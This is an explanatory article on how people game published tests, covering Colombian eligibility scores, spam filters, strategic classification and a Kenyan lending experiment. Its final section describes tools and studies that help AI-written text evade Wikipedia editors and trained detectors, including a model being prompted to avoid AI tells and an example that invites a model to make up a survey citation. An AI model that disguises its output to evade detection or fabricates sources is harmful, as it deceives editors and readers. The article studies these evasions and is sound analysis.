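# How adversaries adapt to published AI tests and filters

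## What is published when a test is published

A test is a procedure that gives an input or an AI system a score or a verdict. Email providers test messages for spam, antivirus companies test programs for malicious code, and AI developers test the requests that people send to chatbots. Outsiders often learn what a test looks for, either because the tester publishes it or because they work it out from the results. The people the test is meant to stop can then change what they submit until it passes. Economists have studied this behaviour in welfare programmes and schools, and computer scientists study it in spam filters and image recognition under the name adversarial machine learning.

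Colombia offers an unusually well-measured example. In the 1990s, municipal officials interviewed households door to door for a Census of the Poor so that the government could direct social spending to the poor. A formula turned each family's answers about schooling, housing, household members and utilities into a score from 0 (poorest) to 100. In urban areas, families with a score of 47 or less qualified for subsidised health insurance. Some time after July 1997, the national planning agency explained the formula to municipal administrators in a presentation and a pamphlet. Camacho and Conover (2011), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, found that a sharp break then appeared in the distribution of scores exactly at the eligibility threshold, with many people at or just below 47 and far fewer just above it.

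In the 2010 working-paper version, Camacho and Conover used about 18 million individual records from 1994 to 2003 to estimate the size of the drop at a score of 47 in each year. The estimates for 1994 to 1997 were between 0.02 and 0.08, and none was statistically significant. The estimate jumped to 0.87 in 1998 and peaked at 1.68 in 2001. (These are presumably percentage points, since the paper's charts plot the percentage of people at each score.) The formula does not produce such a break, because the roughly 16 billion possible combinations of answers give a smooth distribution. The 1999 recession does not explain the break either, since household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, in which nobody stood to gain from a low score, show no break at 47.

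Most of Camacho and Conover's evidence suggests that local officials altered the scores. Some families may also have lied, and the researchers mention stories of people hiding possessions or borrowing children for the interview. When they recalculated the scores from the recorded answers, the results matched in most cases, so whoever cheated had usually changed the answers rather than the arithmetic. They also found some 415,000 people whose families shared suspiciously similar answers with others in the same municipality and month. Of these, 97% fell below the threshold, compared with half of the respondents in the 1993 national survey. One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods on a single day, all with a score of 31 and all under the same supervisor, coordinator and data-entry clerk. The break was larger where mayoral elections were close,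 but only in the six months before a vote. By a rough calculation, about three million people in a country of 40 million had their scores changed.

Around 1998, when the formula was released, voters also came to understand the system better. Until then, many Colombians believed that an interview alone entitled them to benefits, so local politicians held more interviews before elections. As voters learned that only a low score counted, lowering scores became the better way to please them. Municipalities also processed the interviews themselves with a scoring program from the central government, so officials could in principle have found out by trial which answers lowered a score before they had the formula. The figures up to 1997 give no sign that they did so on any scale. The timing is strong evidence that the pamphlet mattered, but it cannot separate the pamphlet's effect from that of better-informed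 voters. For the second census, which began in 2003, the government wrote a new questionnaire and kept the new formula secret. Bottia, Cardona and Medina (2008), whom Camacho and Conover cite, still documented manipulation by individuals in that census.

### The parts of a test

A spam filter has the same basic parts as the Colombian score and is easier to analyze. A filter is a test whose result decides whether an input gets through. Most modern spam filters are classifiers, programs that sort inputs into classes (here, spam and legitimate mail) using patterns in examples that people have labelled.

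Suppose a simple filter gives a message 4 points if it contains the word "pills" and 3 if it contains "winner", and subtracts 2 for "meeting" and 1 for "invoice". It blocks every message that scores at or above a threshold of 5. An advertisement with both "pills" and "winner" scores 7, so the filter blocks it.

The filter produces a false positive when it blocks a harmless message, such as a pharmacist's note to a colleague about pills and the winner of the office raffle, and a false negative when it delivers spam, such as an advertisement that avoids all the listed words. The false positive rate is the share of harmless messages that the filter blocks. If it blocks 2 in every 1,000, the rate is 0.2%. Lowering the threshold from 5 to 3 would stop more spam but also block more harmless messages. Customers mind losing real mail, so the provider has to keep the threshold fairly high, which makes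 it easier for spammers to stay below it.

An adversary is anyone who gains when the test gives a wrong verdict. With spam, this is the sender. In Colombia, the adversaries were largely the officials who administered the test, and a tester who watches only the applicants will miss this kind of cheating. The payload is whatever the adversary needs to keep, such as the spammer's sales pitch and link to the shop. Tampering means changing an input so that it passes without changing what the test was meant to detect. If the spammer adds "meeting" and "invoice" to the advertisement, its score falls from 7 to 4 and the filter delivers it with the pitch and link intact. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a guide to terminology from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, traces the first demonstrations of tampering against additive spam filters like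 this one to two research papers from 2004.

Some changes are what the tester hoped for. A shop that stops mailing strangers and writes only to its own customers has changed the filter's input, but nobody would call that tampering. Outsiders can find it hard to tell such changes from tampering, and *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points to work in several disciplines on this problem of separating real improvement from strategic gaming of a metric.

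Tampering in this sense targets a finished test, but an adversary can also interfere earlier by corrupting the data from which a classifier learns. Vassilev and colleagues call the first kind of attack evasion and the second poisoning. A spammer who adds "meeting" to an advertisement evades the filter without changing its rules. If the provider retrains its filter on messages that users have marked as legitimate, the spammer might instead open hundreds of accounts and use them to mark advertisements as legitimate. The next version of the filter would then let through undisguised advertisements. Researchers demonstrated poisoning against spam classifiers as early as 2008. When a developer uses a filter to screen training data, an adversary can combine the two attacks by altering a document so that it passes the filter and then poisons the model.

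### Criteria, items, code and scores

An organisation that "publishes its test" may be releasing very different things.

| What becomes public | For a spam filter | For the Colombian census |
|---|---|---|
| The criteria | The list of words and points, or general advice to senders | The formula in the pamphlet |
| The test items | The sample messages on which the provider checks its filter | The questionnaire |
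| The code or model | The program, with the weights it has learned | The scoring program |
| The score of each submission | The points for one message, or only "delivered" or "blocked" | The family's score |

Guidance content is published material from which people can learn what a test checks for, including its criteria, items and code. How much they learn depends on the detail. A spammer learns little new from "We penalise misleading subject lines". The Colombian formula was much more detailed. Camacho and Conover reprint its weights in their published appendix. A cement floor added 3.70 points compared with a dirt floor, and a toilet connected to a sewer added 6.83 compared with no toilet. An official facing a family with a score of 52 could see that changing the toilet answer would lower the score to about 45, and that changing the floor answer would not lower it enough.

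Performance feedback is what an adversary learns from how the test responds to the adversary's attempts. It can be as detailed as a score to several decimal places or as limited as the fact that a message never arrived. Each submission made to see the response is a query.

A tester keeps more control over performance feedback than over guidance content. Anyone can read a published pamphlet as often as they like without the tester knowing, and nobody can recall it. Feedback comes from queries, which reach the tester one at a time, so a provider can count them, slow them down or close the account that sends them. But even a tester that publishes nothing gives feedback, because a spam filter has to deliver or block each message, and a spammer with a mailbox at the same provider can check whether it arrived. Releasing the filter's code removes the provider's control over queries, because a spammer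 can then run a copy on a private computer and make as many queries as the computer can handle, without the provider seeing them.

Computer scientists sort attacks by what the adversary knows. In a white-box attack, as Vassilev and colleagues define it, the adversary has full knowledge of the system, including its design and training data. In a black-box attack, the adversary knows little or nothing about the system's internals and can at most submit inputs and look at the outputs. Many real cases fall between the two and are called grey-box. For example, the adversary might know a model's general design but not its weights, the numbers set during training. White-box access is often an unrealistic assumption, but researchers make it to find out how a system would hold up against the best-informed attacker.

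An adversary who knows little about a system can still defeat it. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of 4,600 web pages that a commercial detector of phishing sites (fake sites built to steal passwords) had marked as uncertain. Researchers found 100 that someone had altered to mislead the detector. The attackers had mostly cropped, masked or blurred images, and there was no sign of the mathematical optimisation that much of the research literature focuses on.

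### Two pieces of advice

Social scientists usually explain cases like the Colombian one by Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who was writing about monetary policy. In his original wording, which *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) reproduces, an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for the sake of control. The better-known version, that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure, comes from Strathern, according to *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026). The essay *goodhart as epistemologist* argues that Goodhart was not objecting to targets in general, and could hardly have done so while working for a central bank. His narrower version is more useful here. The word "winner" marks out spam only as long as spammers have no reason to avoid it. Once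 a filter acts on the word, they do, and its connection to spam weakens. This can happen without publication, but a published list of words lets every spammer learn at once which ones to avoid.

Kerckhoffs's principle comes from a list of six requirements for military ciphers that Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist, published in 1883. The second, as translated in Petitcolas (2023), *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, is that the system must not depend on secrecy and "can be stolen by the enemy without causing trouble". In modern terms, a cipher's security should rest on the choice of key alone, and its designers should treat everything else as public knowledge. Claude Shannon put it more briefly: "the enemy knows the system". Petitcolas also concludes from Kerckhoffs's list that any secret is a place where a system can break, so a designer should have few secrets and be able to replace them easily.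 Designers can follow the principle without publishing their systems, because it only concerns what they should assume while designing.

Goodhart's law and Kerckhoffs's principle seem to give opposite advice about whether to publish a test. Goodhart's law suggests hiding the formula, as Colombia did the second time. *Fixed-Point Theorems and the Ethics of Radical Transparency* (2025) proves a version of this: if an audit is fixed, fully published and checks only a stand-in for good behaviour, someone can write a program that passes it and misbehaves anyway. A follower of Kerckhoffs would answer that a test was already broken if it fails once outsiders read its formula. Park and Park (2026) favour openness in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, but grant that published details can give attackers a roadmap. In *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025)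 likewise accept that concealment can make an attack harder, and object mainly to relying on it as the chief protection.

Much of the apparent conflict comes from a difference between ciphers and tests. A cipher has a key, a small secret that its users can change without changing the method. An examination board has a similar secret if it publishes the syllabus but withholds the questions and writes new ones each year. The simple spam filter has no such secret. Its list of words and points is the whole method, so a spammer who has read it knows exactly what to add. A published list helps adversaries more when the inputs are easy to change. In Colombia, a data-entry clerk could falsely record that a family had no toilet. The pamphlet would have been much less useful if the central government had checked that answer against the sewerage company's records.

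## What it costs to change an input and to disclose a rule

If the Colombian government had checked families' answers against the sewerage company's records, an official who wanted to hide a toilet would have had to forge a bill or bribe someone at the company. The check would have raised the manipulation cost, which is whatever an adversary spends or loses by changing an input. This includes money, time and damage to the payload. For example, a spammer who deletes the link to the shop may get the message delivered but will lose the sales. A tester who knows these costs can predict who will tamper and by how much, and can look for a rule that still works after people have read it and reacted.

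Researchers usually model this as a game in which the tester moves first by committing to a rule. The adversary sees the rule and changes the input if the gain from passing exceeds the manipulation cost. The tester can foresee this and picks the rule that will give the best results after the adversary has responded.

### Spammers against a filter

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) describes an early version of the game. It begins with a naive Bayes filter, then the standard type for spam, whose designer has not considered adversaries. The designer measures how much more often each word appears in spam than in legitimate mail and takes the logarithm of that ratio as the word's points. The filter then uses the points in the same way as the earlier example with "pills" and "winner".

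The spammer knows the points and earns 20 for each spam message that gets through, but every change has a cost. For a message that the filter would block, the spammer works out how far the score is above the threshold and looks for the lowest-cost set of changes that closes the gap. If that set costs less than 20, the spammer makes the changes. Otherwise, the spammer sends the message as it is.

The designer then responds with an improved filter that adds up, for each incoming message, the probabilities of all the spam messages a spammer would have disguised as that message. A message that scores just below the threshold because of a few unusually innocent words therefore becomes more suspicious than before.

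Dalvi and colleagues tested both filters on 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages sent to a linguistics mailing list. In the runs below, they treated blocking a legitimate message as ten times as bad as missing a spam message.

| What the spammer could do | Spam missed by the standard filter (of 481) | Spam missed by the improved filter |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94 | not applicable |
| Add up to 20 words | 481 | 93 |
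| Add up to 200 characters | 477 | 94 |
| Replace up to 20 words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

By adding 20 words to each message, the simulated spammer got every message past the standard filter. The improved filter did about as well against the padded messages as the standard filter had done against unpadded ones. It also blocked fewer legitimate messages (none in most runs, compared with two for the standard filter). Spammers in this model hardly ever send an undisguised advertisement, so a message that looks like one is probably from a legitimate sender.

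These figures show the improved filter at its best, because the simulated spammer behaved exactly as the filter's designer assumed. Each side knew the other's costs and gains, which Dalvi and colleagues concede is unlikely in practice, and the spammer assumed that the filter had not changed. When the researchers ran the game for more rounds, the filter's performance kept swinging between two levels. Spammers added the most innocent-looking words, which then became common in spam and stopped looking innocent. After spammers dropped them, the words looked innocent again and the cycle repeated.

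Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, point out that each player in the original game adapts only once. In their own version, where both players choose at the same time, they found that the defender has to pick at random among several rules.

### Committing to a rule

In the standard game today, which economists call a Stackelberg game, the tester moves first. Brückner and Scheffer applied it to adversarial learning in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (2011). In their model, the tester chooses a weighted sum of features, and the adversary's penalty for changing an input grows with the square of the distance between the old input and the new one.

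Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, gave the game a more general form, with players called Jury and Contestant. It has these parts:

- a population of possible inputs x, some more common than others
- a target h(x), which is 1 if x deserves acceptance and −1 if it does not
- a cost c(x, y) of changing input x into input y
- a published rule f, which gives every input a verdict of 1 or −1

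A Contestant who starts at x moves to the input y that maximizes f(y) − c(x, y), the verdict minus the cost of the change. Turning a rejection into an acceptance raises the verdict from −1 to 1, a gain of 2, so Contestants move only if they can reach an accepted input at a cost below 2. The Jury's payoff is the probability that the verdict on the changed input matches the correct verdict for the original input. The strategic maximum is Hardt and colleagues' term for the highest payoff any rule can achieve.

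Hardt and colleagues dropped an assumption common in earlier research, that one side's gain is the other's loss, because it fits many tests badly. For example, when a good student gets into a good college, both benefit.

The game has a simple solution when costs are what Hardt and colleagues call separable. In the simplest case, every input has a cost, and moving from x to y costs the difference, or nothing if y costs less. In their example, a school favours applicants from homes with many books because it has learned that such children do well. Going from 50 books to 100 costs a family the price of 50 books. Anyone who decides to move will move to the lowest-cost input that the rule accepts, so two rules with the same lowest-cost accepted input let in the same people, even if the rules differ otherwise. The Jury therefore only needs to find the best cut-off on cost, which it can do by trying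 different values on labelled examples. The resulting rule gives no weight to anything that people can change for free, no matter how well it predicted quality in the past.

Other kinds of cost make the Jury's problem much harder. Hardt and colleagues prove that finding the strategic maximum is NP-hard even when the cost is a metric, meaning that a change costs the same in both directions and making it in several steps never costs less than making it directly. An efficient method for any NP-hard problem would also yield efficient methods for many other problems that have no known efficient solution. For a population of size |X| in which all inputs are equally common, it is NP-hard even to get within 1/|X|^η of the maximum, for any constant η above zero.

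The proof translates a well-known logic puzzle into a population in which every move has a cost of either 1.5, which a Contestant will bear, or 2.5, which is too much. Accepting one input attracts everyone who can reach it at a cost of 1.5, whether or not they deserve to pass. Choosing which inputs to accept then amounts to solving the puzzle, even for a Jury that knows who deserves to pass. But the theorem concerns the worst case and a precision that tightens as the population grows, so a real test may still be easy to optimise. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) again describes the best rule as intractable to compute. It also examines how hard it is to find a rule that is merely stable, meaning that the tester would have no reason to change it after retraining on the behaviour it provokes.

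Hardt and colleagues also tried their method on 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of which were spam. They assigned rough costs to changing each of 15 features. Removing a phone number or web address had a high cost, since the spammer would lose business, and changing the number of words had a low one. Their rule beat a standard classifier against simulated spammers, even when the spammers changed little and when the researchers deliberately gave their method the wrong costs.

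### Raising the pass mark

A small example shows what a tester gains by planning for tampering, and who pays for it. Suppose an exam board wants to pass candidates whose true score is at least 10. Passing is worth 1 to each candidate, and each point costs 0.5 to fake, perhaps because someone is selling the answers. If the board sets the pass mark at 10, a candidate with a true score of 9 can buy one point for 0.5 and gain 1. A candidate with 7 would need three points for 1.5, which is more than a pass is worth. Two points is the limit, so everyone from 8 upwards passes. (At exactly 8, the candidate would only break even. Under Hardt and colleagues' convention this candidate stays put, so the line falls just above 8.)

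A board that expects this can raise the pass mark to 12. The candidate with 9 now needs three points and gives up. A candidate with 10.5 buys 1.5 points for 0.75 and passes. The board again passes the people it wanted to pass and fails the rest.

But candidates with true scores between 10 and 12, who deserve to pass, now have to cheat to do so. This costs 0.75 at a true score of 10.5 and 0.25 at 11.5. Only candidates with 12 or more pass without cheating. The Jury's payoff counts only correct verdicts, so it leaves out these costs. Milli, Miller, Dragan and Hardt study this burden in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2019).

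### Weights and costs

Many tests determine an amount instead of a pass or a fail. For example, a lender may set a higher credit limit for customers with higher scores. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, study the simplest rule of this kind, α + βx, where x is some behaviour, β is its weight and α is a fixed amount that everyone receives. They assume that changing the behaviour by s costs ½cs², where c differs between behaviours and between people. The first small change therefore costs almost nothing, and each further change of the same size costs more.

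Suppose a behaviour has a weight β of 2 in the score, and shifting it by s costs the person ½cs², with c = 4. Each extra unit of the behaviour adds 2 to the score, while the marginal cost is 4s, so the person gains by shifting until 4s equals 2, at s = 0.5. This raises the score by 2 × 0.5 = 1 and costs ½ × 4 × 0.25 = 0.5. In general, the behaviour shifts by β/c and the score rises by β²/c, so doubling a weight quadruples the inflation.

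If everyone has the same cost, this does no harm, because all the scores rise by 1 and the tester can lower α by 1 to compensate. But someone with a cost of 1 instead of 4 shifts by 2, and their score rises by 4. They now score 3 points higher than a person with a cost of 4 who had the same score before the tester announced the rule. Halving the weight to 1 shrinks the gap to 0.75, but the tester then also makes less use of the real information in the behaviour.

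A manipulation-robust rule strikes a balance between these two effects. Standard methods choose α and β to fit people's past behaviour. Björkegren and colleagues choose them to fit the behaviour that each possible rule would produce, with the shift β/c already included. The result usually gives less weight to behaviours that are easy to change. It can give them more weight if the people who find them easy to change are the ones the tester is looking for, since the change itself then carries information. (A footnote in the paper counts quadratic costs among the separable ones, but they do not fit Hardt and colleagues' definition, so the simple cut-off described earlier is not enough here.)

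Many companies keep their rule secret and retrain it whenever behaviour changes. Björkegren and colleagues simulated this with three behaviours and a population in which a random half of the people faced costs of changing their behaviour ten times as high as the other half. A standard rule had a squared error of 0.25 on the original data and 4,198 once people responded to it. Retraining reduced the error to 1,491, but a second retraining raised it to 4,215. After a thousand rounds, the error still had not settled, and ranged from about 1,100 to 8,400. The robust rule had a higher error than the standard rule on the original data, 7.27, but its error was only 6.86 when people responded. The researchers chose the simulation's settings to show how badly retraining can perform. In other simulations, which used data from their experiment in Kenya, a rule retrained about four times performed nearly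 as well as the robust rule before its performance began to decline.

### A field experiment in Kenya

Lenders in Kenya offer small loans through phone apps and decide how much to lend partly from how applicants use their phones. In 2018, an estimated 27% of Kenyan adults had such a loan outstanding. Customers have good reason to work out what the apps reward, which made this a natural setting for a test. Financial regulations prevented Björkegren and colleagues from making loans, so they built an app that collected similar data and paid cash rewards. In the AEA RCT Registry, where economists record their plans in advance, they wrote that they expected about 1,200 participants. A larger budget later raised the number to 1,557.

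Participants installed the app at a research centre in Nairobi. It recorded over 1,000 measures of phone use, such as calls, texts, battery level and location, and set a weekly "challenge". In some weeks the challenge had no task, which showed how people normally used their phones. In other weeks the app offered a randomly chosen payment for a randomly chosen behaviour, such as 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call. A few challenges deducted money instead.

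People received offers at random, so the researchers could attribute differences in behaviour to the payments. They estimated the cost of changing each behaviour by finding the values that best matched the observed changes. Sending a text had a cost of 0.035, which implies that a reward of one cent per text would lead the average person to send about 29 more texts a week. Making a call had a cost of 0.48, which implies about two more calls a week for a reward of one cent per call. Receiving a call cost more than twice as much as making one, since it takes someone else's cooperation. Average call length was almost impossible to change. People at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found manipulation twice as easy as those at the 10th.

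The last stage tested complete rules. The app might offer up to 1,000 shillings "if the Sensing app guesses you are a high-income earner", or if it guessed that the participant was intelligent or married. The researchers randomly varied whether they used a standard or a robust rule, and whether they kept it secret or disclosed it. When they disclosed a rule, participants saw the reward for each behaviour in plain words and could move sliders to see what they would earn. Nobody who had seen a disclosed rule later received a secret challenge for the same characteristic.

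The standard rule for income added 0.625 cents for each outgoing call, deducted 0.395 for each text sent and added 0.065 for each text received. With the adjustment, the robust rule kept most of the weight on calls, at 0.542, but cut the deduction for sent texts to 0.107. It also replaced received texts with evening texts, which were somewhat harder to manipulate.

Across all the challenges, 38.5% of the estimated changes in behaviour went in the direction the rule rewarded when participants had to guess the rule, compared with 75.4% when it was disclosed. The next table gives the root mean squared error over all challenges, a measure of the typical gap between what the app paid participants and what it should have paid given their actual characteristics.

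| | Rule kept secret | Rule disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard rule | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Manipulation-robust rule | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Disclosing the standard rule increased its error by 23%. The disclosed robust rule had an error 9.3% higher than the secret standard rule, which is the relevant comparison for a lender considering a switch from a secret standard rule to a public robust one. The robust rule's error was about 11% higher when disclosed than when secret. Björkegren and colleagues estimate that switching to robust rules removed 59% of the increase in error from disclosure, but the standard error is almost 19 percentage points, so the true figure could be far from that.

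The robust rule's advantage under disclosure is statistically significant when all the challenges are pooled (p = 0.021), but not for the income challenge alone (p = 0.495). Phone use predicted income and intelligence only weakly, explaining about 3% of the differences between people, so none of these rules was very accurate to begin with. In the paper's August 2026 online appendix, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) say they favoured characteristics for which the standard and robust rules differed noticeably. They acknowledge that this tends to select cases more sensitive to manipulation, so the benefit may be smaller elsewhere.

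### Improvement and tampering

Making more phone calls does not raise anybody's income, so in Kenya every response to the income rule was tampering. But some exam candidates respond to a pass mark by studying. Hardt and colleagues' game does not account for this kind of real improvement. The Jury's payoff compares the verdict with what the original input deserved, so if a candidate starts at 9, studies and earns a genuine 11, passing them counts as an error.

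Changing an input is an improvement only if that input causes the quality the tester cares about. Studying raises a student's knowledge as well as the mark, while buying the answers raises only the mark. In the case of the school that favours homes with books, if having books at home makes children better readers, then parents who buy books in response are doing what the school would want. But if the books are only a sign of parents who read to their children, buying books that go unread will change nothing. The school can't tell which is true from its old records, because they would show the same link between books and grades either way. The tester needs to know about cause and effect, as Miller, Milli and Hardt point out in the title of their 2020 paper, *Strategic Classification Is Causal Modeling in Disguise*.

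One response is to use only features that cause the outcome. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020), an earlier version of the Kenyan study, cites Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) for this approach and notes that it can make adapting to the rule desirable, as when an exam gets students to learn. But people can fake causes too, and a tester who discards every other feature may lose a lot of information. In simulations based on the Kenyan data, dropping the most manipulable behaviours sometimes made predictions worse, and in extreme cases left nothing that predicted the outcome well enough to use.

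The tester can also influence how people respond, because they tend to choose the less costly option. If gaining a point costs a candidate 0.3 in study time or 0.5 on the black market, a candidate who is one point short will study. If the price of answers falls to 0.2, the same candidate will buy them. The tester can shift candidates from cheating to studying without changing the pass mark, either by supervising exams more closely, which makes cheating more costly, or by improving teaching, which makes studying easier.

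When a test relies on what people say about themselves, lying is often the easiest way to adapt because they only have to change their answers. In Indonesia, Banerjee and colleagues (2018) found that adding a question about flat-screen televisions to a census led people to underreport owning one by 16% in a later survey, apparently to look poorer.

### Unknown and unequal costs

Everything so far depends on the tester knowing what manipulation costs. Björkegren and colleagues spent months paying volunteers to measure this, but an email provider can't do the same with spammers. As a cheaper alternative, they asked 171 people, most of them online survey workers, to guess how Kenyans would respond to payments for various behaviours. The costs implied by these guesses had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured costs. Even so, in simulations, rules built on the guesses predicted income under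 disclosure substantially better than the standard rule did, and predicted intelligence about equally well. Together with Hardt and colleagues' results on Apontador, this suggests that even a rough idea of which features are easy to change is useful.

Good cost estimates do not guarantee good forecasts either. The Kenyan model predicted an error of $4.02 for the disclosed robust rules, close to the observed $4.13. For the disclosed standard rules it predicted $7.78, but the observed error was $4.64. People exploited the standard rules much less than the model predicted. A tester who relied on it would have overestimated the danger of publishing a standard rule.

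When faking costs some adversaries more than others, no single pass mark is right for all of them. Suppose half of the exam candidates can fake a point at a cost of 0.5, as before, while the other half have no contacts and face a cost of 1. With the pass mark at 12, well-connected candidates need a true score just above 10 to pass, but the others need one just above 11, so the board fails some who deserve to pass. With the mark at 11, the board treats the second group correctly but passes well-connected candidates with a true score of 9.5. Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan examine unequal costs of this kind in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (2019).

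The model can also be wrong about what the adversary stands to gain. Hardt and colleagues assume that a rejected Contestant gains nothing from tampering. In Dritsoula and colleagues' game, attackers who are caught keep their reward but incur a separate penalty. The paper's example is malicious apps that earn money before the app store removes them. A stricter filter discourages such an attacker only if detection comes soon enough or the penalty is large enough.

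Finally, in the standard game the adversary knows the rule without having to discover it. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) drops this assumption. In practice, adversaries may have to spend time and money to discover a rule, but they can then use it many times. According to a 2015 Bloomberg report that Björkegren and colleagues quote, a scam artist spent several months studying how an African phone lender approved loans, using 30 different SIM cards to generate data. He then took $30,000 from the firm in a single day and vanished.

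## What an adversary learns from published criteria, code and models

If the African phone lender had published its rule, the scam artist could have skipped most of his months of study. How much work an adversary can skip depends on what the tester releases. Written criteria show what to change, but the adversary still has to guess when an input has changed enough. Released code lets the adversary check each attempt in private. With a model's weights, the adversary can calculate which small change will lower the score the most.

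### Written criteria

WikiProject AI Cleanup, a group of volunteer Wikipedia editors, has tracked machine-written text in the encyclopedia since late 2023. In August 2025 the group published *Signs of AI writing*, a guide to help other editors recognise such text. The Decoder's *Here's how to spot AI writing, according to Wikipedia editors* reports that some of the signs are stylistic, such as "stands as a testament", "breathtaking" and sections that end with "In summary". Others are traces of careless work, including placeholder codes that ChatGPT leaves where a link should be, and references to books whose ISBNs fail a checksum. The editors warn that people also write this way, since language models learned from human writing, and recommend looking for several signs together.

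By the end of the month, the journalist Thomas Smith was advising readers to paste the guide's whole list into a chatbot's instructions and tell it to avoid everything there (*How to disguise your AI writing*, 2025). He also recalled that an earlier sign, the em dash, was a good way to spot AI text for a short time, until the tools that generate it began to avoid em dashes.

In January 2026 the developer Siqi Chen turned the guide into *Humanizer*, an instruction file for Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, which lets people benefit from the editors' work without reading the guide. The software index Ecosyste.ms dates the project to 18 January. The file consists of plain English that the model reads before it rewrites a passage, with a before-and-after example for each sign, and contains no detector. The list grew from 24 patterns to 29, according to the version history in wey-gu's copy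 of *Humanizer*, and the copy that the AI company Nous Research installs by default with its Hermes agent has 34.

Some signs are much harder to remove than others. It's easy to replace "serves as" with "is", but harder to fix a vague claim that "experts believe" something. One of Chen's examples replaces a sentence about experts' opinion of the Haolai River with one about its endemic fish, "according to a 2019 survey by the Chinese Academy of Sciences". The original sentence mentions no survey, so a model that follows this example has to find one or make one up. If it finds a real survey, the article improves in the way Wikipedia's editors wanted, but if it makes one up, the text passes a quick reading and an editor has to search for a survey that doesn't exist.

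The guide is much less precise than the Colombian formula. It has no points or threshold, so a writer who has removed ten signs cannot tell whether an editor will still be suspicious. This uncertainty hardly matters for stylistic signs, because a writer can have a model remove all of them with almost no effort. It helps editors more with signs that take work to remove.

Widespread use of such a list may also create new signs of AI text. Tech Brew's *AI can write fast, but sounding human is harder* suggests that if every chatbot avoids the same words and constructions, their absence could give the text away. Similarly, in Dalvi and colleagues' simulated spam game, words that spammers added because they looked innocent soon stopped looking innocent. Humanizer's rule to drop the hyphens from common compounds could easily have this effect. It changes "a high-quality, data-driven report" to "a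 high quality, data driven report".

### Human readers and trained detectors

If a rewrite removes every sign on the list, an editor who relies on the list will have little to go on. But some people seem to notice more than a list can convey. In WHYY's *How not to be mistaken for a chatbot*, the researcher Liam Dugan says the people who are good at spotting AI text seem to be those who use AI models often and have a lot of practice. His colleague Chris Callison-Burch doubts that people are good at it in all conditions, and says they think they are good at it when they know the telltale signs. If both are right, Humanizer should work best against inexperienced readers who rely on the guide, but this is a guess because neither Chen nor Tech Brew tested it on Wikipedia's editors.

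Commercial detectors such as Pangram and GPTZero are classifiers trained on large collections of human and AI text, and they can detect statistical patterns that nobody has described. Avoiding the signs listed in a guide written for people doesn't necessarily remove those patterns. When Tech Brew's reporter ran a passage of about 50 words through Humanizer, GPTZero still rated the result as 100% AI-written. One short passage is weak evidence, but a larger experiment supports the same conclusion.

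In *Agents Can Use Base Models to Evade AI Detection*, Dhingra and Pruthi (2026) had Claude Opus 5 answer 400 prompts, ranging from story ideas to health questions. Pangram gave the answers an average score of 0.774, where 1 means that all of the text looks AI-written. When the researchers told the model to avoid the stylistic tells of AI prose, the average rose to 0.820. Most of the rise came from one set of tasks, in which the answers draw on a supplied document. Scores on the other three sets were already between 0.96 and 1 and barely changed. The instruction was general and did not include Wikipedia's list, so a more detailed one might work better. Another method lowered the score to 0.245 but cost up to 30 times as much per answer.

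### Commercial rewriting tools

Several companies sell "humanizers", tools that rewrite AI text so that detectors classify it as human-written. Estimates of how well they work vary widely between studies.

In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) compared Pangram, GPTZero, OriginalityAI and an older open-source detector based on a model called RoBERTa. They used 1,992 passages in six genres, including news, résumés and restaurant reviews, with AI-written versions from four leading models of the time. Pangram produced almost no false positives or false negatives on medium and long passages, and it still missed few AI-written passages after a humanizer called StealthGPT had rewritten them. GPTZero and OriginalityAI did well on unaltered text but were vulnerable to the humanizer. Jabarian and Imas considered the RoBERTa detector unsuitable where errors have serious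 consequences.

A year later, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) found in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* that Pangram could fail almost completely. They collected 642 abstracts of papers in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology. They had Google's Gemini 3 Flash produce three versions of each: one polished from the abstract alone, one polished with the full paper at hand, and one written from scratch from the paper. They then ran all the AI versions through the humanizer Undetectable AI. The table gives the share of AI versions that each detector missed.

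| | Papers from 2013–2015 | Papers from 2023–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram, before the humanizer | 19.4% | 13.5% |
| Pangram, after the humanizer | 98.5% | 96.6% |
| GPTZero, before the humanizer | 44.2% | 38.4% |
| GPTZero, after the humanizer | 96.0% | 96.1% |

The "before" figures understate the detectors' performance, because they treat a human abstract polished by Gemini as AI text. Pangram missed fewer than 3% of the abstracts that Gemini wrote from scratch, and GPTZero missed about 15%. The prompts had asked for natural or human-sounding prose, so this is further evidence that such a request does little against a trained detector. It is harder to find a similar explanation for the "after" figures, and lowering the detectors' thresholds a little would not have fixed the problem. Karr and colleagues counted a score of 0.5 or more as AI, but for the recent papers Pangram's average score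 after the humanizer was only 0.03 to 0.04.

Neither detector flagged any of the original abstracts from 2013 to 2015, when nobody could have used a chatbot to write them. Pangram flagged 14.9% of the recent originals and GPTZero flagged 8.9%, but some of these may have been written with help from AI. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) also reports low false positive rates for both detectors on essays submitted before ChatGPT's release, when only the label "AI" counts. Pangram's rate was much higher when its "mixed" label counted too.

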